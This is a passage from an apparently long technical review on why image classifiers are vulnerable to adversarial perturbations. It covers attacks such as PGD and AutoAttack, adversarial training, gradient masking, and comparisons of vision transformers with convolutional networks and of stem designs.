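# Architectural causes of adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers: stem layers, self-attention and frequency dependence

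## What is an adversarial perturbation, and which parts of a classifier are suspected?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and outputs a label, such as "goldfish" or "fire truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, usually invisible to a person, chosen to make the classifier err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and this changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave it.

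Ten years later, Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, still saw no consensus on the mechanism. Proposed explanations concern the training data, the number of pixels, or the architecture, meaning the kinds of layers in the network and how they are arranged.

### Threat models, attacks and training

Measuring robustness to small perturbations requires a definition of "small". Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use a distance measure and a radius ε. For an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, the threat model is the set of valid images within distance ε of x. An image z in that set is an adversarial example if the classifier's highest score on z is for a class other than c.

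Most of the literature measures perturbations by one of three distances, ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) uses the following limits for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 4/255, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to 4/255. Under ℓ2, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation may be at most 2. Under ℓ1, the absolute changes may total at most 75, which is enough to take 75 values from zero to full brightness. A perturbation within any one of these limits can exceed the others. Changing every value in a 224×224 colour image by 4/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 6, three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing 75 values from 0 to 1 meets the ℓ1 limit but breaks the ℓ∞ limit.

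Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and threat model. A better attack might cause more errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the loss L, a number that is large when the classifier's output is far from the right label, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel value to make the loss rise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, repeat the step

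$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where θ stands for the weights, y for the true label and α for the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest point inside the threat model. A single step of size ε is the fast gradient sign method, the older attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got tightly bunched final losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

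That was too optimistic as a general rule. Croce and Hein traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the usual choice of loss, and assembled AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the classifier, up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

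Standard training chooses the weights that make the average loss on unaltered images small. Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the objective. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training against it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so a few steps of PGD stand in for it: the training program perturbs each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly.

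### How many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a very simple classifier, a weighted sum, to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. The score is w·x, with one weight per pixel value, and a perturbation η changes it by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the attacker increases the score most by giving every entry size ε and the sign of its weight. The score then increases by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁.

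A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the weights have an average absolute value of 0.001 and ε is 4/255, or about 0.0157. The score then shifts by 0.0157 × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 2.4. If the score is the log-odds of one class against another, this shift lowers the classifier's confidence from 90% to about 46%, although each value contributes less than 0.00002 to the change on average.

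Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. With random signs and equal-sized weights, the typical shift is about 0.006, nearly 400 times smaller. For the same reason, training on noisy images gives little protection against adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on images with random noise, and it still misclassified 86.2% of fast gradient sign examples, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

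The worst shift depends on the threat model. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, to a first approximation, an ℓp attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the weighted sum, the gradient is w.

| Threat model | Worst shift of w·x | With 150,528 weights of size 0.001 |
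|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ε × sum of absolute weights | 2.4 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2 | ε × Euclidean length of w | 0.78 |
| ℓ1, ε = 75 | ε × largest absolute weight | 0.075 |

Assuming equal weights understates the strength of an ℓ1 attacker, because in a real network some pixels matter far more than others and the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on those.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d, because networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights, typically about 1/√d in size. (For the image above, 1/√d is about 0.0026, so the assumed 0.001 was modest.) They proved the same growth for deep networks before training, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged, and in their experiments it persisted after training unless they regularised strongly. This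 result counts against architectural explanations, but the proof covers only networks built from ReLU units, including convolutional ones, and it predates vision transformers.

Deep networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the network's response had many bends even within a small perturbation, and more of them along the fast gradient sign direction than along a random one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that first-order predictions closely matched the damage they measured. These findings are compatible because a response with many small bends can still rise at a steady average slope. The linear example is best read as an account of how small changes add up, but the exact amount has to be measured.

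### One image through two networks

The argument about architecture mostly concerns two families, the convolutional neural network (CNN) and the vision transformer (ViT). A CNN applies the same small filters at every position in the image. ResNet-50 is the usual example. Its stem (the first layers, which turn pixels into a smaller grid of features) applies 64 filters of 7×7 pixels to a 224×224 photograph, moving two pixels at a time. This produces a 112×112 grid with 64 numbers at each position. A pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood, again in steps of two, and leaves a 56×56 grid.

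Four stages of residual blocks follow. Each block runs its input through three convolutions (1×1, 3×3, 1×1) and adds the result back to that input. Over the four stages the grid shrinks from 56×56 to 7×7, while the count of numbers at each position grows to 2,048. The classifier head averages over the 49 positions and turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores, and softmax converts those scores to probabilities. Researchers in different fields use the network in this off-the-shelf form, as in *A novel method for identifying rice seed purity* (2024) and *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025).

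A vision transformer begins by cutting the same photograph into 14 × 14 = 196 non-overlapping squares of 16×16 pixels. This first stage, the patchify stem, then projects each square linearly to a feature vector, called a token. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes the projection as a convolution whose filter size and step both equal the width of a square. It differs from ResNet's stem in its longer step and lack of overlap.

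The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, 12 of them in the mid-sized version, ViT-B. Each block contains a self-attention layer, where every token becomes a weighted average of all tokens:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,V x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

Here Q, K and V are learned matrices and k is the length of the vectors Qx. The averaging weights a are computed from the tokens, so they change with the image. A small network then processes each token separately. The grid stays at 196 tokens throughout, and a linear head computes the 1,000 scores, usually from one extra token processed alongside the others. Because attention averages over all the tokens, a change to a single pixel can reach every token in the first block, whereas in ResNet-50 it spreads outwards over many layers.

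The stem can be changed independently of the body. ConvNeXt, a later CNN, has a patchify stem with 4×4 squares, and Singh and colleagues gave a ViT a convolutional stem, in which four successive convolutions each halve the grid. That convolutional stem differs from ResNet's, which has a single large convolution and a pooling layer.

### Coarse and fine detail

Another way to take an image apart is by spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness varies across it. Broad shapes and smooth shading are low frequencies; fur, fabric and pixel-level speckle are high ones. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For an image I of width W and height H,

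$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{W-1}\sum_{n=0}^{H-1} I(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(um/W + vn/H)}$$

and the size of F(u,v) gives the strength of the wave with u cycles across the image and v cycles down it. In an image 224 pixels wide the finest possible wave has 112 cycles, with light and dark columns alternating pixel by pixel. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and weakens the high ones, as a blur does.

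The Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so a researcher can filter a perturbation separately from the image. Shao and colleagues do this with a closely related transform. They transform the PGD perturbation, set the unwanted frequencies to zero, transform back, and add the result to the clean image. A classifier's frequency reliance is the set of frequency bands it depends on. Researchers measure it either by filtering the classifier's inputs or by examining the spectrum of its adversarial perturbations.

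### The suspects and their rivals

The stem is suspected because it shrinks the image in large steps, which may cause fine pixel-level changes to appear as coarse structure in later layers (aliasing). Self-attention is suspected because it updates each token using a weighted average of all tokens, so a small change to one token can alter both the values being averaged and their weights. A classifier that depends on fine, high-frequency detail is also suspected of being easy to fool, because an attacker can change that detail without a person noticing.

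Other explanations do not depend on a particular architecture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial vulnerability to patterns in the data that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change. They perturbed the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, until a standard network classified each one as a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled each image with that class and trained a new network on the result. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues did not exclude other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) later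 distinguished "adversarial bugs", examples that exploit weaknesses of one trained network and fail on networks of the same design trained from different random starts. In their tests on standard networks, bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the perturbation was very small, and attacks that used fragile patterns in the data became dominant as it grew.

The other main rival explanation is the number of inputs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of images. From 64×64 to 400×400 pixels, this fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and over 20 on another. The larger images have 39 times as many values, though,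 so the total length of the perturbation rose even as the change per value fell. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the architecture causes the trend.

### What would count as evidence of a cause

With so many possible causes, a difference in robust accuracy between two networks proves little by itself. Shao and colleagues compared networks that others had trained and released. Their ViT-B/16 has 87 million weights and was pre-trained on 14 million images, while their ResNet18 has 12 million weights and used no extra data. When the transformer is more robust, the reason could be self-attention, the stem, the size, the data or the training recipe. They defended this approach by arguing that a single shared recipe may suit one design and handicap another, and they included two CNNs with even more pre-training data. The comparison still shows only a correlation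 between design and robustness.

To test whether a component causes vulnerability, researchers change it while keeping training, model size and attack fixed. Singh and colleagues adversarially trained a small ViT from random weights, once with its patchify stem and once with a convolutional stem that barely changed the number of weights. Under AutoAttack, ℓ∞ robust accuracy was 31.8% with the patchify stem and 34.4% with the convolutional one. The comparison is slightly less clean for their later, stronger networks, because the versions with a convolutional stem had 100 extra epochs of standard training before adversarial training. Swapping a component also measures its effect only under the training recipe used.

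Frequency reliance is harder to test because it results from architecture, data and training together, rather than from a single component that experimenters can remove. Filtering the images or altering the training to change it will usually change something else as well.

Coppola and Lee instead intervene inside a trained network. They ran a clean image and its perturbed copy through a small ResNet, then replaced chosen first-layer channels (the outputs of individual filters) in the clean run with those from the perturbed run. Replacing three particular channels out of 16 cut accuracy by 98%, while most other sets of three had marginal effects. This establishes where the perturbation does its damage in this network, but only retraining can show whether a different first layer would have made the network more robust.

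### Masked gradients

A careful swap can still give misleading results because of gradient masking. PGD uses the model's gradients to search for adversarial examples. If those gradients don't provide a useful direction, the attack stalls and the measured robust accuracy stays high, even though adversarial examples exist and a better attack would find them.

A classifier's gradient can vanish even without an elaborate defence. Multiplying all of its scores by 1,000 preserves their order, so every decision and every adversarial example stays the same. But softmax then gives the top class a probability so close to 1 that, on correctly classified images, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. Croce and Hein found a similar problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradient vanished for almost every pixel value, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough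 to make PGD far more effective.

The problem has been common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradients made unusable by steps with no derivative, randomness, or computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. They broke six completely and one partly. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues withstood their attacks, with 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. Two years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but two. The difference was more than 10% for 13 models.

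Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- an attack without access to gradients beats one that has it;
- an attack with no size limit still fails on some images;
- random search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses;
- a larger radius brings no more success.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a network can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. Shao and colleagues also attacked each network with perturbations made on a different one, a check that needs no gradient from the target. Such checks matter for architecture because a new layer can change the scale of the scores or the shape of the gradient without removing any adversarial examples. If the evidence that a layer helps comes only from PGD, the gain may reflect a failure of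 the attack, so a result that also holds under AutoAttack deserves more weight.

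## Are vision transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks?

Vision transformers' reputation for robustness comes mostly from comparisons of released models. In a 2021 comparison, Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on each one, using 1,000 ImageNet test images. The table shows some results from the 2022 revision of their paper, at two very small ℓ∞ radii.

| Model | Family | Weights (millions) | Extra pre-training images | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.001 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.003 |
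|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 49 | 14 million | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 87 | 14 million | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | transformer | 22 | none | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| Swin-S | transformer, local attention | 50 | none | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | CNN | 25 | none | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| ResNet50-swsl | CNN | 26 | 940 million | 8.1% | 0.0% |

The plain transformers do much better. Shao and colleagues doubt that extra data explains this, because the ResNet-50 trained on 940 million additional images did worse than the one trained without them. Size does not fully explain it either. DeiT-S/16 has slightly fewer weights than ResNet50-32x4d and used no extra data, but still had 17 points higher robust accuracy at ε = 0.001.

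These radii are tiny, however. An 8-bit image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255 (about 0.0039), so a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step. At ε = 0.005, just over one step, ViT-S/16 kept 0.5% and ResNet50-32x4d kept nothing. Every model in the table was at zero by 0.01, which is still below the usual benchmark radius of 4/255 (about 0.0157). For these models, which had only standard training, nearly all of the transformers' advantage is at perturbations too small for an ordinary image file to store.

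Training also matters as much as the family does. Shao and colleagues tested several versions of the 87-million-weight ViT-B design. At ε = 0.001, DeiT-B, which was trained without extra data, kept 20.4%, and the version trained with 14 million extra images kept 39.8%. A third version kept 59.8%. It also used no extra data, but was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Results within this one architecture therefore differed by up to 39 points, compared with 27 points between ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d.

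Swin is a transformer that restricts self-attention to small windows of the image and shifts them between layers. Swin-S looked more robust than ResNet50-32x4d under PGD at ε = 0.001 (40.0% to 28.2%), but AutoAttack reversed the order, as the table shows.

Shao and colleagues also computed a guarantee that does not depend on any particular attack. They add random noise to many copies of an image, clean each copy with a separate denoising network, and let the classifier vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two classes win the vote with probabilities p_A and p_B, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

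$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, this guarantee reached a radius of 0.5 on 44.8% of images for DeiT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. But it covers the whole system of noise, denoiser and classifier, and the radius depends on how well the classifier copes with imperfectly cleaned pictures. ResNet-50 labelled only 47.8% of those correctly, against 64.8% for ViT-S/16. Much of the transformers' lead here may therefore be tolerance of noise, which is a form of corruption robustness.

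An attack that slightly bends the image, rather than changing its pixel values directly, left almost no gap: ViT-S/16 kept 12.4% and ResNet18 11.8%.

### A comparison at equal size

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such studies compared large transformers with small CNNs and trained them using different data, training lengths and augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures). They trained DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights, and ResNet-50, a CNN with about 25 million, on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs. Accuracy on clean images was 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

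Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. That gap of about 4 points compares with 17 points between the public checkpoints. At ε = 4/255, both networks fell to 0%.

Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255, using a single PGD step per image to save computing time. This worked for ResNet-50, but DeiT-S reached only about 4% robust accuracy against a five-step PGD attack. They traced the failure to DeiT's augmentation, which randomly distorts images, blends pairs of them and pastes pieces of one into another. Adding an attack to these augmented images made them too hard to learn from. Increasing the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs raised DeiT-S's robust accuracy to about 44%.

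ResNet-50 now trailed by 9 points under AutoAttack, so Bai and colleagues tried giving it parts of DeiT's recipe. Training collapsed with DeiT's optimiser, AdamW, and became unstable with strong augmentation. They did improve ResNet-50 by replacing its activation function, the non-linear step between linear layers, with the one DeiT uses.

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
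|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The change closed the gap completely. The gain was slightly larger under AutoAttack (9.1 points) than under PGD (8.0 points), which makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation. Because an activation function is part of a network's design, the experiment shows an architectural effect on robustness, but not an effect of self-attention.

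### Why a smooth activation helps

The two functions are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. They look alike from a distance, but ReLU has a corner at zero. Its slope is 0 for every negative input and 1 for every positive one. If a small change to the image moves a unit's input from −0.01 to 0.01, the unit's slope jumps from 0 to 1. GELU's slope over the same interval rises only from about 0.492 to 0.508.

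Such jumps can disrupt adversarial training in two ways, because it uses gradients both to attack the image and to update the weights. First, the attack follows the gradient at the current image. If many units switch on or off during a step, that direction may no longer increase the loss by the end of it, and the network trains on weak adversarial examples. This matters most when the attack has only one step, as it did here. Second, the optimiser adjusts the weights using the gradient at the perturbed image. With ReLU, a slight change in the perturbation can change that gradient abruptly, which makes the updates erratic. Bai and colleagues took the idea of replacing ReLU from earlier work on "smooth adversarial training", which had found that several smooth alternatives help.

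### Does one recipe favour one family?

Bai and colleagues' own trials give some support to Shao and colleagues' concern that a shared training recipe may disadvantage one design. When they adversarially trained DeiT-S with ResNet's usual recipe, its clean accuracy dropped by 6.6 points to 59.9%, and its robust accuracy under 100-step PGD by 8.4 points to 31.9%. They attribute the drops to transformers overfitting without strong augmentation, and to gradients in attention layers differing greatly in size, which AdamW corrects for but ResNet's simpler optimiser does not.

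The objection has less force against the 35.5% tie, because each network in that comparison kept the optimiser and augmentation that worked for it. But the result covers only one pair of fairly small networks, one radius, and a low-compute form of adversarial training. Bai and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a separate test with textured adversarial patches, once ResNet-50 was trained with DeiT-style augmentation.

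DeiT-S was, however, more robust than ResNet-50 to image corruption. On ImageNet-C, a set of images with noise, blur and similar damage, DeiT-S had a corruption error of 48.0 and ResNet-50 had 57.9 (lower is better). The best training recipe Bai and colleagues found for ResNet-50 reduced its error only to 52.3. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S's outputs still had an error of 54.2, whereas a DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 had 49.3. This is fairly good evidence that something in the transformer's design helps with damage that no attacker has optimised, and it may be one reason the broader claim of "robustness" has lasted.

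Later papers have drawn on both sides of the dispute. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) cites a study by Benz and colleagues in which attacks with full access to the network needed larger distortions to fool ViTs than CNNs, and attributes this to self-attention. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey of transformer failures, accepts the criticism of early comparisons and concludes that ViTs often handle natural corruptions better than CNNs but remain as vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

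### Perturbations that do not carry over

Transfer attacks, which use perturbations made on another network, provide a different argument for transformers. Shao and colleagues made perturbations with the fast gradient sign method, because earlier work had found that one-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones. Perturbations made on CNNs rarely fooled ViTs, while those made on ViTs fooled CNNs more often. Perturbations generally transferred well between networks of the same family.

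This helps someone defending a ViT against an attacker who can develop attacks only on a CNN, but it is weak evidence of how close the ViT's nearest adversarial example is. Suppose two of the weighted-sum classifiers described earlier have weights of equal size whose signs agree on 60% of the pixel values. The worst perturbation for the first moves the second's output in the direction the attacker wants on 60% of the values and in the opposite direction on 40%, so it achieves only 20% of the largest possible shift. Yet the two classifiers are equally vulnerable to perturbations made for them. Poor transfer shows that two networks are weak in different directions, and a direct attack on the ViT can still find the directions in which it is weak.

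The example is symmetric, so it cannot explain why perturbations transferred better from ViTs to CNNs than in reverse. Shao and colleagues suggest that perturbations made on ViTs depend less on fine patterns peculiar to one model. A simpler possibility is that standard CNNs are more sensitive to small changes from any source, which would fit the noise results above.

Some attacks designed for convolutional networks also transfer to vision transformers. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), adversarial patches designed for CNN-based object detectors fooled ViT classifiers in 40.04% to 99.97% of cases. This does not contradict the results for tiny perturbations, because a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount. The lowest and highest rates came from networks with the same ViT-B/16 design but different pre-training, which again suggests that training has a large influence.

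### The most robust models in 2025 and 2026

In practice, the small differences between standard networks matter less than the robustness each family can reach with adversarial training. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking based on AutoAttack. To limit gradient masking, it accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying. The table shows part of its list of downloadable ImageNet models as of March 2025, for ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255.

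| Place | Model | Family | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | transformer | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| 2 | Swin-L, earlier recipe | transformer | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| 8 | Swin-B | transformer | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| 9 | ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | CNN | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| 12 | ViT-B, convolutional stem | transformer | 76.3% | 54.7% |
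| 23 | Swin-B, 2022 recipe | transformer | 74.7% | 38.3% |
| 25 | ResNet-50 | CNN | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| 26 | ViT-B, 2022 recipe | transformer | 68.4% | 34.4% |

A transformer leads narrowly. The second-place Swin-L and fifth-place ConvNeXt-L come from the same 2023 study and have almost the same number of weights, and their scores differ by 54 images out of 5,000. The two Swin-B entries share an architecture, but their scores differ by 18 points because their developers trained them differently. Robustness under standard training is also a poor predictor of robustness after adversarial training. With standard training, Swin did worse than ResNet-50 in Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack tests, but with adversarial training it ranks first here.

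On the small images of CIFAR-10, by contrast, CNNs hold the first 42 places in the same list. The best CNN reaches 73.7% at a radius of 8/255, and the best transformer reaches 57.6%. Many of the leading CNNs were trained with large amounts of extra or artificially generated data, so this ranking does not isolate the effect of architecture either.

Other recent comparisons have the same difficulty. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a toolkit for training robust models, reports that an adversarially trained ViT-S/16 beat a ResNet-50 of similar size by 4.3 points of robust accuracy. With the toolkit's training recipe, the ViT-S/16 also scored 3.7 points higher than Bai and colleagues' transformer of the same size, so changing the recipe made nearly as much difference as changing the architecture family. Both differences are smaller than the 9 points that ResNet-50 gained from GELU.

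In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) chose four robust models for an experiment with human viewers. Under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images, accuracy was 42.2% for ResNet-101, 49.7% for ViT-B/16, 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L and 62.3% for Swin-L. The models also differ in size, from 45 million weights for ResNet-101 to almost 200 million for ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, and ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule.

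Their experiment tested a different kind of error, using pictures from an image generator that two of the models confidently classified into different categories. People then chose between the two categories. Each choice agreed with exactly one of the two models, so the models' average agreement with people had to be 50%. The four models could still have differed, but all fell between 48.6% and 51.3%. People agreed with the transformers no more often than with the CNNs.

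### How much comes from scale?

A plain transformer has the highest adversarial accuracy on ImageNet in this literature. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adversarially trained ViT-g/14, a ViT with about a billion weights, on more than a billion web images. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, over 11 points more than any model in the March 2025 list. To reduce the computation needed, they trained first on shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with stronger ones. Training still took about 12 times as much computation as the earlier Swin-L.

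Their smaller runs help separate the sources of the improvement. The robust accuracies here were measured with a 20-step PGD attack, which gives somewhat higher figures than AutoAttack would.

| Model | Training images besides ImageNet's 1.28 million | Images processed in the first stage | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 54.7% |
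| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 68.2% |

Moving from ViT-B to ViT-L added 2.2 points, more varied data added 1.4, and longer training on that data added another 2.2. The remaining rows change several things at once. The benefit of a larger model also depended on the data and training schedule. The still larger ViT-H/14 scored only 0.2 points higher than ViT-L/16 when both were trained on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points higher when both had the additional 13 million images and the longer schedule.

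All of these models are transformers, so the improvement from 52.5% to 68.2% does not show which family is better. Wang and colleagues made two direct comparisons with ConvNeXt under their recipe. On ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 by 54.2% to 52.5%. With LAION-400M added, ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%. This may mean that transformers make better use of very large datasets. But ViT-L/16 also has about 50% more weights than ConvNeXt-L, and the comparison doesn't include a billion-weight CNN trained on a billion images.

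The best remaining evidence for transformers comes from attacks that were absent from training. Wang and colleagues list a Swin-B and a ConvNeXt-B from the same earlier study, both trained only against ℓ∞ attacks and with nearly equal ℓ∞ robustness. Swin-B's accuracy was 47.9% against ℓ2 attacks and 23.9% against ℓ1 attacks, compared with 44.7% and 21.2% for ConvNeXt-B. Singh and colleagues likewise found that ViTs generalised best to these unseen attacks when both families had convolutional stems, although ConvNeXt was stronger against ℓ∞. Self-attention may not explain all of this advantage, since a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem reached 49.4% against ℓ2 and 23.6% against ℓ1, about level with Swin-B.

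## How much does the choice of stem change robustness?

The stem is the easiest of the suspected components to test because researchers can replace it without changing the rest of the network. Several groups have done so with adversarially trained networks, and some swaps changed robust accuracy by more than ten points. One group's results favour a patchify stem and others' favour a convolutional one, but most of this apparent conflict arises because the groups use "convolutional" for quite different designs.

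### The stems, layer by layer

A stem's kernel is the square of pixels that a filter covers, and its stride is the distance the filter moves between one output and the next. If the kernel is wider than the stride, neighbouring outputs share pixels. Most stems also include an activation function and a normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers to a standard range. Batch normalisation computes the rescaling from many images at once, and layer normalisation computes it from a single image.

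| Stem | Layers | Normalisation and activation | Pixels behind each output | Pixels between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet's | 7×7 convolution, stride 2; 3×3 max-pooling, stride 2 | batch normalisation, ReLU | 11×11 | 4 |
| Postponed downsampling | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | batch normalisation, ReLU | 7×7 | 2 |
| Patchify, ConvNeXt | 4×4 convolution, stride 4 | layer normalisation only | 4×4 | 4 |
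| Patchify, ViT | 16×16 convolution, stride 16 | none | 16×16 | 16 |
| Convolutional, for ConvNeXt | two 3×3 convolutions, stride 2 | layer normalisation and GELU after each | 7×7 | 4 |
| Convolutional, for ViT | four 3×3 convolutions, stride 2 | layer normalisation and GELU after each | 31×31 | 16 |

*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) took postponed downsampling from RegNet, a family of CNNs. This design omits ResNet's max-pooling and instead halves the grid in the first block of the body.

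Singh and colleagues used the two convolutional stems at the bottom of the table. The four-layer stem comes from earlier work on standard training, where it made ViTs less sensitive to the choice of optimiser. It shrinks the image by a factor of 16 in each direction, which is too much for ConvNeXt, so they designed a two-layer stem for that network. Neither stem adds much to the size of a model. The four-layer stem gives ViT-S 3.3% more weights and 8.1% more computation. For ConvNeXt-T with the two-layer stem, the increases are 0.1% and 2.9%.

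### Three sets of ablations

The main evidence comes from ablations, experiments that change one component at a time. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, added the features of ConvNeXt to ResNet-50. Singh and colleagues swapped stems in three newer networks, and Peng and colleagues varied the stem of ResNet-50 in finer steps.

All three groups trained on ImageNet against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The ℓ2 column gives accuracy against attacks with an ℓ2 norm of 2, which were not used in training.

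| Source | Network | Stem | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ robust accuracy | ℓ2 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | ResNet-50 | ResNet's | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| | ResNet-50 | patchify | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-S | patchify, 16×16 | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| | ViT-S | convolutional | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% |
| | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | patchify, 16×16 | 69.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
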